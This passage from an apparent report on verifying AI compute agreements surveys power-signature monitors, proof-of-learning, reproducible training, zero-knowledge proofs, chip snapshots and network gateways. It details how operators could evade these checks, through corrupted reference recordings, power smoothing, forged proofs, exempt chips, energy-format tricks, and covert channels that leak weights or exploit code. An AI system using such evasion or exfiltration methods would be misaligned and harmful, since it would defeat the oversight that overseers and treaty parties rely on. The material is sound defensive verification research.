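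In the middle row, the verifier would quickly notice that the alarm never stopped, and would record the missing activity. In the last row, the detector had never been fitted to idling, so idling scored high and pushed up the threshold. Hidden training then scored below the threshold and raised no alarm, so this useless monitor looked just like a good one to the verifier.

A dishonest operator could cause a silent failure on purpose by running training during the reference recordings. Kimpson found that a fairly small amount of training could make the monitor miss some hidden runs. He compares the problem to warhead verification, where inspectors match a warhead against a template and the hard part is showing that the template came from a genuine warhead. The verifier has to witness the recordings in conditions where the operator can't train. The recordings also have to be spread over several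 days, because with a short reference from one day, the monitor wrongly flagged 29 per cent of token generation recorded on other days.

The verifier can look for silent failures with a positive control, which means running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. A working monitor flagged 100 per cent of windows of ordinary training, and one that had silently failed flagged 0.17 per cent. But the control has to resemble the work that a cheat would hide. In one test with a corrupted reference, the monitor flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training but missed every window of the hardest hidden run, so a control that used only ordinary training would not have revealed the fault.

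An alarm also means something different for each question. When the chip ran undeclared scientific-style calculations, Kimpson's check was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time, while a classifier built to find training raised no alarm. Both were right, because the work was undeclared but was not training. Like unaccounted-for plutonium, an alarm from a signature check is a reason to investigate rather than proof of cheating.

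A complete declaration might be short for the port agent, with one scanner running all day. A cloud company serving dozens of models would have a much longer one and would need new recordings whenever it changed its software. Kimpson tested one model of 168 million parameters and didn't measure how a longer declaration would affect accuracy or recording time. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training and other undeclared work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. These ranges already overlap, and each extra declared workload could increase the overlap.

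### Loads that look like training

A power reading shows when a chip draws current, but not why. Kimpson and colleagues gave three classifiers simulated power recordings of five loads that do not train a model, and each classifier labelled all five as training at least 97 per cent of the time. The loads included a repetitive non-AI program, inference requests arriving at regular intervals, and a hardware controller that kept adjusting the power. Another load performed every step of training and then discarded the result. No detector that relies only on power can tell this load from real training, because their power recordings are the same.

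An operator trying to hide something has no reason to imitate training, so the discarded-update program is mostly a theoretical worry. The other loads could make honest operators look suspicious. Large batches of inference, such as tests of a new model on thousands of questions, may also run in a regular cycle. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of known innocent rhythms for each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. But the verifier would then stop treating those rhythms as suspicious, even if training produced them.

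Electrical equipment produces its own oscillations. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reports that the utility Dominion observed an oscillation of 14.7 to 14.8 cycles a second for about two hours in an area full of data centres. That is far above the range the tracker covers, but a meter taking two instantaneous readings a second would record it as 0.7 to 0.8 cycles a second, in the middle of that range, just as a fast wheel can appear to turn slowly on film. Averaging each reading over half a second would shrink this false signal to about 4 per cent of its size, so a verifier has a reason to average for as long as the tracker allows.

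A facility may also have permission to fine-tune models or train small ones. The tracker would detect the rhythms of those runs too, but it can't measure how much computation each run uses.

### When operators smooth their power

Large swings in power can damage equipment and destabilise the grid, so data-centre operators have good reason to remove the rhythm the tracker depends on. Meta has already done so in its 150-megawatt data centre, which holds 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Ardestani and colleagues report that software smoothing completely removed the pulses caused by training and slowed the work by less than 3 per cent. Nvidia offers smoothing as a feature of the GB200. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (2026) proposes smoothing power with batteries and supercapacitors together.

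This is the most serious challenge to the claim that hiding takes much more compute. If ordinary smoothing defeats the tracker, concealment would require perhaps 3 per cent more compute rather than 93 per cent, and the operator would have an innocent explanation for using it. In the earlier table, the detection rate needed for deterrence rose from 23 to 33 per cent when hiding cost nothing, and smoothing would also make detection harder.

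Smoothing may not defeat the tracker, however, because a load that looks flat on a graph can still contain a weak rhythm. In a simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the tracker detected every run when the operator smoothed its power use in software, at every strength of smoothing they tried. That result depends on their model of training, and nobody has published a test of the tracker on a cluster like Meta's.

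Kimpson and colleagues accept that a large enough energy store between the chips and the meter would flatten the metered load entirely without slowing training, though the operator would have to buy and maintain the equipment and would waste some energy. They didn't simulate this. They propose putting a meter between the store and the chips, or on the store itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the store is inside the racks, the meter has to move closer to the chips, and the verifier loses some of the convenience of a single meter for the whole building.

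Two of the three studies recorded a single GPU and the third used simulated power, so none measured a cluster. Kimpson and colleagues also measured the rhythm on a single A100, where it amounted to only about 0.4 per cent of the card's power because one card has no others to synchronise with. They plan to measure real training on many GPUs with an external meter but don't yet have the equipment. The companies that own large clusters treat facility power data as proprietary, so outside researchers can't easily check the simulated traces against real ones. Meta's smoothing results show that at least one company has recordings that could help with this check.

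## Proving that a declared training run took place

Power readings can suggest that a cluster is training, but they don't reveal which model it is training or on what data. An agreement may depend on those details. Suppose the port and grid agents agree that the port agent may train a code scanner, but only on the port's own software. The grid agent then needs evidence that the declared run produced the finished scanner, and that the port agent didn't add a library of attack code to the training data. The port agent can offer a record detailed enough for the grid agent to repeat parts of the training, or a mathematical proof that the grid agent can check without repeating any of it.

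### Saving checkpoints and repeating segments

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed a record of this kind so that the owner of a stolen model could show who had trained it. The operator's part has three steps:

1. **Record the start.** The operator saves the starting weights and says how it drew them at random. If it started from an existing model, it supplies that model's own proof.
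2. **Log the training.** At every step it logs which examples it used, a hash of them, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Every k steps it also saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights.
3. **Seal the record.** It encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it.

The verifier then does the following:

1. **Test the start.** A statistical test checks whether the starting weights look random. This stops an operator from presenting a trained model as a lucky starting point. In one of the experiments, weights failed the test after an average of only seven updates.
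2. **Choose segments.** The verifier measures how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints. In each epoch (one pass through the training data) it picks the Q largest moves, because honest updates tend to be small and an invented stretch of training would probably leave a jump.
3. **Repeat them.** It loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment, repeats the k steps with the logged data, and compares its result W′ with the operator's next checkpoint W. It accepts the proof if the distance d(W′, W) is no more than a tolerance δ in every segment.

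If the verifier checks Q segments per epoch, each k steps long, it repeats a share Qk/S of the run, where S is the number of steps in an epoch. Jia and colleagues trained two image classifiers for 200 epochs of 390 steps. With one checkpoint per epoch, checking even one segment per epoch would mean repeating the entire run. A checkpoint every 39 steps would cut the verifier's work to 10 per cent of the run, but the operator would have to store ten times as many copies of the model. The verifier would also see nearly all the training data, because the chance that an example avoids the checked segments in all 200 epochs is 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one in a billion.

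### Why the check needs a tolerance

Repeating a training run honestly rarely gives exactly the same weights, because computers round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.01. Different GPUs divide long sums among their cores in different ways, so they make different rounding errors. Each training step then builds on the errors of the one before.

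Jia and colleagues measured the resulting gap as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating a single step of the smaller classifier's training left a gap of 0.001. Repeating the whole run, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, left a gap of about 0.96, almost as large as the gap between unrelated models. Software settings meant to make the calculation deterministic reduced the gap to 0.57, but slowed training and made the classifier less accurate. The verifier therefore has to check short segments, with a tolerance larger than the gap caused by rounding errors but smaller than the distance between unrelated models.

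A dishonest operator can exploit any discrepancy that the tolerance δ allows. Suppose an honest repetition moves the weights a distance u from the last checkpoint, and the operator's false next checkpoint lies a distance v from that same checkpoint. The two results can be at most u + v apart, so if u + v is no more than δ, the false checkpoint passes whichever direction it lies in. A smaller tolerance would make this harder but would reject more honest operators. Longer segments would make honest training move the weights further, but the rounding errors would also grow.

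Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof would take at least as much work as training the model. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that several later papers showed how to forge such proofs. Making forgery at least as much work as training is also too modest a goal for arms control. A thief gains nothing from a forgery that takes more work than honest training, but an operator hiding a dangerous model might accept the extra work.

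### Tying a model to its training data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) set the stricter goal of catching false claims about training data even when the operator has spare compute. They call this proof-of-training-data. The operator gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints.

The operator must first commit to its data. It hashes every example, combines the hashes with a random number of its choice, and hashes the result to produce a seed. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of one example would change both unpredictably, so the operator can't train on forbidden data and then look for a permitted dataset that leads to the same weights. It also can't design examples to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when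 each example is used.

The verifier then tests what the model remembers. A language model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. For an example d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d.

If the model's average loss is 3.2 on text it has never seen and 3.0 on d, then M is 0.2. M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, then fade. An invented checkpoint won't show this pattern, and the verifier can check for it using only forward passes.

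The size of the jump also helps show whether the operator skipped some of the declared data. The verifier finds the jump size that 10 per cent of held-out texts fall below. If the model trained on the declared texts, far fewer than 10 per cent of them should fall below that size. If 1 per cent do, the operator skipped at most about a tenth of the declared texts. If 5 per cent do, it could have skipped up to half.

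When the verifier applies the new tests to 1 per cent of the data, they use about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original run, not counting any segments the verifier repeats. In experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, the tests detected a record spliced together from two different runs. They also detected checkpoints that the researchers had made by blending two others. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models, up to 1 billion parameters, but seemed weaker near the end of training.

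The tests are much weaker against undeclared additions, which would worry the grid agent most. A verifier can't test whether a model remembers text the verifier has never seen. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5 per cent of computer code to one segment, the weights moved unusually far, which would lead a verifier to repeat that segment and find the discrepancy. But they accept that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection. Even a billion tokens of attack code would be only 0.01 per cent of the data in the first section's run on 10 trillion tokens.

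The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the operator can't commit beforehand to data that the model generates during training. It also requires the operator to show the verifier its most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the checks on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to outside networks. They describe their tests as an opening proposal rather than a provably secure scheme.

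### Making the repetition exact

If every machine produced identical results, the verifier could set the tolerance to zero. Srivastava and colleagues came close to identical results by training with 64-bit numbers and rounding to 32 bits after each layer. Differences between machines usually affect only the digits that rounding removes. Occasionally a value lies so close to a rounding boundary that one GPU rounds it up and another rounds it down. The operator therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the verifier copies its choices.

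The results matched exactly across three types of Nvidia GPU, both when training an image classifier with 23 million parameters and when fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the operator and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the verifier. The size of the logs is the main obstacle to using the method on larger runs. The GPT-2 log took about 20 megabytes per 512-token step, or about 40 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a run on 10 trillion tokens would fill about 400,000 terabytes, and a larger model would need more. Almost all of the log goes unused, because the verifier needed only about 20 corrections per step, but the operator can't predict which ones the verifier will need.

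In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) avoid the logs by making every machine do its additions in the same order. Most of them work for Gensyn, a company that wants to train models on a network of GPUs whose owners don't trust one another. Their library, RepOps, added about 60 per cent to the training time of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on one A100.

Exact results also let a referee settle disputes with little computation. If two parties carry out the same training run and get different weights, they compare hashes of their checkpoints to find the first step where they disagree, then the first operation within that step. The referee recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. With 20 checkpoints in each round of the search, each party has to repeat less than 6 per cent of the run. The method gives the right answer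 if at least one party is honest, but both parties have to do the full training run. The grid agent could be the second party if it had enough accelerators and the port agent were willing to share its data.

In September 2026 Gensyn reported a much larger demonstration. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100s. Active training took just under 28 days. Gensyn published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer, even one with a different make of processor, and should get exactly the same bits.

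Without hashing, the reproducible version ran about five times slower than heavily optimised PyTorch code on the same hardware. Hashing at every step, as in the actual run, made it nearly seven times slower, at 169,000 tokens a second against PyTorch's 1.136 million. The reproducible version also used 8-bit numbers for much of its arithmetic to save time, and its final loss was about 0.2 higher than a standard version's. Gensyn expects to remove most of the hashing overhead by moving the hashing onto the GPU.

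Exact results remove the need for a tolerance, but a verifier who checks only some steps can still miss a cheat. Suppose an operator trained on undeclared data in just one of Open-1B's 80,957 steps and published an honest hash of the result. Every other step would replay perfectly. A verifier who checked 1,000 steps at random would have only a 1.2 per cent chance of finding the altered step, but would almost certainly catch an operator who had altered 1 per cent of the steps. Even one step can matter because a few examples may be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Gensyn's answer is to have many volunteers check different steps. At the speed each GPU reached in Gensyn's tests, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and 2.4 years to replay them all.

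A verifier might avoid the slowdown by leaving the operator's software unchanged and imitating the operator's GPU. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces the matrix multiplications of several Nvidia GPUs on ordinary processors, bit for bit. It matched all its large test multiplications and requires only the model of GPU that did the original work. A full training run also includes other operations and the exchange of gradients between chips, which a verifier would have to reproduce just as exactly.

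### Proofs that keep the model secret

Re-execution requires the verifier to see the weights and the data. A zero-knowledge proof would let the operator show the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The operator first publishes commitments, short codes that fix its weights and data without disclosing them. It then expresses the training calculation as a very long set of equations and proves that its secret numbers satisfy them. The verifier checks the equations at random points, where a false answer would almost certainly fail.

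Additions and multiplications translate easily into such equations. Other functions, such as exponentials, need lookup tables, and the operator usually has to replace floating-point numbers with whole numbers. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as substantially harder to prove than inference because it runs for so long, depends on its own earlier results and often involves randomness.

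Early systems handled only small models. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) combines proofs for different layers and training steps. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), this method could prove a forward and backward pass through a network of 10 million parameters within tens of seconds. Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) extended such proofs to long runs by making each step's proof also confirm that the previous proof was valid. The verifier needs to check only the last proof, which stays at about 1.36 megabytes however long the run lasts.

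These proofs are extremely slow to produce. Kaizen takes 15 or 22 minutes, depending on the published account, to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters and a batch of 16 images. Srivastava and colleagues' method needed about six seconds to train and check an equivalent step. Even at 15 minutes per step, proving as many steps of the classifier's training as Open-1B needed would take 2.3 years, though the classifier is 160 times smaller than Open-1B. Arun and colleagues estimate that a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself. At that rate, the cluster described in the first section would need about 240 years to prove its own nine-day run.

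Proving fine-tuning may become practical first. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls it the natural starting point when the operator changes only a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model fixed. This could help security, since an operator might fine-tune a general model to carry out attacks. Another approach is to prove answers to specific questions about the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, a system in which the operator proves that its committed weights came from its committed data, and auditors can then query them. The grid agent might ask whether any of the port agent's training files matched a list of known attack tools.

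The newest figures look far better because they are for an easier task. In *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026), Liang, Guo and colleagues reported proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The operator commits to its finished weights, the auditor chooses some text, and the operator proves the model's loss on that text. The auditor can check the proof in less than half a second. The times cover the model's main operations, not the complete protocol.

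zkLLMPoT doesn't prove that training took place, although its name is short for a zero-knowledge proof of training. Liang and colleagues deliberately leave out the backward pass and the optimiser, so the computation needed for a proof doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. An operator that had stolen the model, or trained it on forbidden data, could produce an equally valid proof. The method is better suited to confirming what a particular model can do.

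| Method | What the verifier learns | Cost to the operator | Cost to the verifier | What the operator reveals | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning (Jia and colleagues) | The checked segments roughly match the record | Storing checkpoints | Repeating the chosen segments | Checkpoints and the data for those segments | About 23 million parameters |
| Proof-of-training-data (Choi and colleagues) | The declared data probably produced the checkpoints | Storing checkpoints and fixing the data order | 1.3% of the run, plus any repeated segments | Data, weights and code | 124 million for false records, 1 billion for the memorisation effect |
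| Rounding logs (Srivastava and colleagues) | The run matches exactly | 1.2–1.4 times the training time, plus large logs | 1.3–1.7 times the training time | Data, weights and settings | 117 million |
| Fixed order of additions (Donaghy and colleagues) | Every checked step matches exactly | 5–7 times the training time | Replaying each step it wants to check | Everything, in Open-1B's case | 1.61 billion |
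| Zero-knowledge proof of every step (Kaizen) | The operator carried out each step correctly | 15–22 minutes per step | Checking one short proof | Almost nothing beyond the claim | 10 million |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a result (Liang and colleagues) | The finished model gets a stated score | 41–131 seconds per proof | Less than half a second | The model's design and its score | 13 billion |

A verifier that wants exact evidence about a whole training run must currently either see the operator's secrets or work with tiny models. Open-1B, the largest run in the table that anyone can replay exactly, is also small by current standards. It took roughly 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1,500 times less than the nine-day run in the first section.

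### Runs that the operator doesn't declare

All these methods start with a run or model that the operator has chosen to declare, so even a perfect proof of the scanner's training gives the grid agent no information about the port agent's other chips. The port agent could also copy the finished scanner and train the copy on attack code, and the proof of the original run would still be valid.

A proof doesn't necessarily show when the training happened. An operator could finish a run in January, claim it as its June work, and use its chips for something else in June. The verifier could prevent this by supplying the random number that goes into Choi and colleagues' seed, since the run couldn't have started before the operator received that number. If the operator also had to publish a hash of the final weights as soon as it finished, the verifier would know the latest date the run could have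 ended.

Even with both dates, the verifier wouldn't know how busy the chips were between them. Open-1B's 48 GPUs achieved only about 5 per cent of their peak arithmetic rate. An operator with secret, faster code that gave identical results could finish the declared run in a few days, claim it took the full 28, and use the remaining time for forbidden work. To rule this out, the verifier would need an account of everything the cluster did, including work the operator would rather not prove.

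## Showing that nothing undeclared ran

One good record can support the port agent's claim that it trained its scanner as declared. To support the claim that its chips did nothing else, the port agent has to account for everything they did. Over any period,

chips × time × throughput = declared work + idle capacity + undeclared work,

where throughput is the number of operations each chip can perform per second. The verifier would like to show that the last term is zero, but can show only that it is no larger than the error in the others. The first section's cluster of 20,000 accelerators can perform about 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP a day. If the account is accurate to within 2 per cent, an operator could use that 2 per cent to complete the nine-day training run unseen in about 14 months.

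Throughput is hard to establish because it depends on the software as well as the chip. The GPUs that trained Open-1B reached only about 5 per cent of their peak rate. If the verifier assumes the peak rate, the operator has to show that the other 95 per cent went unused, but if the verifier accepts the operator's own figure, the operator can understate it and use the spare capacity for undeclared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists estimating the best achievable speed for a given workload and cluster as an open research problem. It still favours tracking compute over electricity, data or algorithms, because electricity has many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little physical space to track easily.

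### Snapshots of the weights on each chip

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed an account of this kind for large training runs. It works in five steps:

1. **The chip logs its work.** At random moments that the operator can't predict, the chip's firmware pauses and copies the model weights in its memory to the operator's storage. It hashes the copy and keeps the hash where the operator can't alter it.
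2. **The operator keeps a transcript.** For every training run, it saves the settings, the data in order and regular checkpoints.
3. **Inspectors choose chips at random.** They compare each chip's serial number with a register, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. **The operator explains each hash.** It has to supply a transcript that leads to the logged weights. A trusted, isolated cluster repeats parts of the run, much as in proof-of-learning.
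5. **The verifier checks the rules.** The same cluster can test whether the data, the settings and the finished model comply.

In a large run, each chip holds only a fragment of the model. But a fragment contains millions of numbers or more, and an unrelated run would almost certainly not produce the same ones, so a single logged fragment can expose a whole run.

An operator might also describe one long, forbidden run as several short, permitted ones, each starting where the last ended. To prevent this, Shavit proposes that every run start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed. The fourth step is the weakest, since Shavit had no provably secure test for a false transcript and didn't supply one in his later work with Choi and Duvenaud.

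### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a fraction f of the chips hold evidence of a violation and inspectors examine n chips at random. The chance that they find at least one is

P(detect) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If f is 1 per cent, 300 inspections give about 95 per cent confidence, as in the earlier example of doctored chips. If f is 0.1 per cent, the same confidence takes about 3,000 inspections. The formula doesn't include the size of the stock, so when f is 1 per cent, 300 inspections give the same confidence for 10,000 chips as for 10 million.

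But a forbidden run needs a certain amount of compute, so f gets smaller as the operator's stock grows. Shavit calculates f as the share of chips that take part in the run, multiplied by the chance that a participating chip has logged a snapshot. If chips log one every ten days on average and the inspections cover a month, that chance is 1 − e⁻³, or 95 per cent.

Take the first section's training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and spread it over a year. At the H100's peak rate it would need about 190 chips. For an operator with 100,000 chips, f is then about 0.18 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance of detection requires roughly 1,270 inspections over the year. Shavit's own examples, also for a 90 per cent chance, show how quickly the burden falls for larger runs:

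| Size of the training run | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Using fewer chips for longer barely helps the operator avoid detection. Each inspection is less likely to pick a chip used in the run, but the run lasts through more rounds of inspection, and Shavit finds that the chance of detection falls by less than 5 per cent. A more awkward limit is that the calculation guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the threshold, because a snapshot from early in a run shows a model that is still within the permitted size. A verifier can allow for this by halving the threshold.

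The world stock was about 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Under the same assumptions, catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in that stock would take about 115,000 chip inspections a year. Shavit supposes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so about 115 inspectors could do the work, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

### When the sample is not random

The formula assumes that inspectors are as likely to pick a chip used to break the rules as any other. Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips in 20 equal buildings, and the 1,000 used to break the rules are all in one building. If inspectors draw 300 chips at random from the whole list, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding one of the 1,000. If they save on travel by choosing one building at random and checking 300 chips there, the chance drops to 5 per cent, because they will probably visit the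 wrong building.

Several owners can also split a forbidden run between them. If each of ten companies contributes 100 of its 100,000 chips, 300 inspections at any one company have only a 26 per cent chance of finding evidence. Shavit considers this a particular danger between states, since a government could force its companies to take part. He proposes sampling from all owners' chips as if they had a single owner, which requires many more inspections and is probably practical only for the largest runs.

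Inspectors cannot sample chips that are exempt from the logging rule. Shavit accepts that some chips must be exempt, because AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and he found no straightforward way for the firmware to tell these from training. An operator would naturally put forbidden work on the exempt chips. Then f would be zero among the chips that inspectors can check, and no number of inspections would detect the work.

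Inspectors may also fail to recognise the evidence when they see it. If they recognise it with probability q, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − fq)ⁿ. A q of one-half roughly doubles the number of inspections needed for the same chance of detection.

### Recording all the traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording what enters and leaves a data centre by putting a gateway on every cable that connects it to the outside world. The gateway hashes the contents of all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator stores the data. The verifier can later pick any hash and demand the data behind it. The operator can't substitute other data, because its hash wouldn't match.

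The data then goes to a secure facility, which re-runs the declared model on the declared inputs to check whether they produce the recorded outputs. The facility needs to check only a random sample. By the same formula as before, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator that misreports 0.1 per cent of its records.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything the gateway sends to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave. To stop the operator hiding messages in its own traffic, the gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet that the operator could set freely, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Some of the replacement values have to be random, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines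 the two. Neither side can then choose the result.

The gateway is meant to keep the results of hidden work inside the data centre, so that a secretly trained model would be of little use elsewhere. It doesn't stop the work itself. Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much could still leak out. The largest channel is the text that AI models produce for customers. Re-execution has to tolerate small rounding differences, and an operator could use that tolerance to encode about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each generating 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second this way. At two bytes per parameter, the first section's 100-billion-parameter model could leak in about 11 hours. Cankaya and colleagues expect exactly repeatable inference to shrink this channel, perhaps almost to nothing.

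A much smaller leak might still matter for the grid agent. The same cluster could send about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures at chosen moments. A large model would take millions of years to leak at that rate, but a two-kilobyte program that exploits a flaw in the grid's software would take about two weeks. Cankaya and colleagues recognise the risk of hidden work with very short results, and say that addressing it requires separate checks on how busy the chips are.

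The gateway's designers have not yet built it, though they think a small team could produce a demonstration in a few months. The design also assumes that the operator has no other way to send data out, such as a concealed radio or signals along the power cables.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a more ambitious system built around similar network taps. It aims to record enough to identify every forward pass, the hardware that ran it and when it ran. The operator adds a manifest listing which hashes belong to which work, and the verifier tests random entries in air-gapped rooms. The draft treats an approved model doing forbidden work, such as the agreed scanner reading the grid's software, as the hardest violation to catch, though the recorded input could expose it.

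The draft's goal is equipment that costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and takes weeks or months to install. Nobody has built such a system, and it would also need constant physical monitoring of the people who enter, the cables, and any radio or sound signals from the servers.

The draft also raises the problem of how to interpret a hash mismatch, which could result from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. An operator could pass off cheating as a malfunction, but a verifier that treated every malfunction as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. The two sides therefore have to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch.

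Sampling the records can show that they are accurate, but not that they are complete. Work that sends nothing through a tapped cable leaves no record, so the verifier also needs an independent estimate of how much work the chips did.

### How much work a power meter can miss

Every operation uses electricity, so measuring electricity is an obvious way to estimate the total. The section on power readings described attempts to recognise training from how power use changes over time. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* instead examines how much work of any kind an operator could hide from a perfectly accurate meter.

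The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the number format and the values involved. On Nvidia's A100, changing the format from 8-bit integers to 32-bit floating point multiplies the energy per operation by about 13.5. The choice of values can nearly double the energy, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors than multiplying varied values. An operator can therefore do its declared work in a way that uses little energy, let the verifier assume that it used more, and use the difference for hidden work.

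Let h be the declared work as a fraction of the most the chip could do in that number format. Let r_max and r_min be the highest and lowest plausible energy costs of a declared operation, and r_hidden the lowest cost of a hidden one. The constant b allows for uncertainty about the power the chip uses when it isn't calculating. As a fraction of the same capacity, the hidden work can be no more than

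h(r_max − r_min) / r_hidden + b.

The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free, so it can't exceed (1 − h)γ, where γ is the speed of the hidden number format relative to the declared one. The smaller of the two limits applies.

For declared work in a 16-bit format, the measured values of r_max and r_min are 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The hidden work that needs the least energy uses 8-bit integers, which take 0.51 picojoules per operation and run at twice the speed. The worst case for the verifier is a chip that declares itself 42 per cent busy (h = 0.42). The energy limit is then 0.42 × 1.09/0.51 + 0.26, or 1.16, and the time limit is 0.58 × 2, also 1.16. The chip could therefore be hiding more operations than it could perform by running full-time in the declared format.

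This is an upper limit, because one schedule of work may not be able to achieve all the savings at once. When the researchers built an actual cheating schedule, it hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity while using the same energy as an honest run. The true worst case therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Extra information lowers the upper limit:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most work the operator could hide, as a fraction of capacity |
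|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-execution at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much energy as the transformer blocks tested | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip was running throughout, never cold | 0.059 |

Re-execution tightens the bound because the verifier measures how much energy the declared work uses instead of allowing for the full range. But that energy depends on the chip's voltage, which varies with its clock speed, and no verifier can currently observe an untrusted chip's clock. Without the clock speed, re-execution leaves the bound at about 1, hardly better than the meter alone. An antenna beside the rack might be able to pick up the clock signal, though the researchers haven't tested this.

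The third row depends on an assumption about the operator's plans. The hidden operations that use the least energy multiply zeros, which achieves nothing useful, so the researchers instead used the energy consumed by two configurations of a real language model's components. They don't claim that all useful work needs at least that much energy. Even at the final figure of 0.059, an operator could hide a lot of compute. If the first section's cluster could hide 5.9 per cent of its sustained output, that hidden share would finish the nine-day run in about five months.

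The time limit suggests that keeping the chips busy with declared work would also reduce hidden work. At an h of 0.95, an operator could hide no more than 10 per cent, whatever the meter recorded. But h measures declared work against the chip's peak rate, and real workloads usually fall well short of that rate. If the first section's accelerators were H100s, their sustained rate would give an h of about 0.4, close to the worst case measured on the A100, even when they looked fully occupied.

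The researchers measured individual A100s, using the chips' own energy counters instead of an external meter. They haven't extended the bound to a whole facility, where an operator could also choose how to divide the declared work among thousands of chips. The calculation assumes that the declared work ran, so the verifier still needs the methods in the previous section.

### Six layers of evidence

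*Verifying International Agreements on AI* breaks the problem into four questions. Did the declared work happen as described? Did it follow the rules? Did the known chips do anything else? Does anyone have hidden chips? It then describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle address all four:

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | Logs and signed reports from the chip | The verifier may not trust the manufacturer |
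| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power and similar readings, plus re-execution | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | People may lie successfully |
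| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Combining layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. A flaw in a chip's firmware, for example, might defeat monitoring on the chip, but it wouldn't stop an engineer from reporting a violation. If three layers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, together they have an 87.5 per cent chance. But an operator can choose the type of violation that is least likely to be detected, so the whole system is only about as strong as its detection of that type. If the verifier would catch hidden work at a known site 87.5 per cent of the time but would find only 30 per cent of hidden sites, a sensible operator who wants to cheat will build a hidden site. A 30 per cent chance of detection would deter cheating in the starting case of the earlier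 table, but not when the gain from cheating is large.

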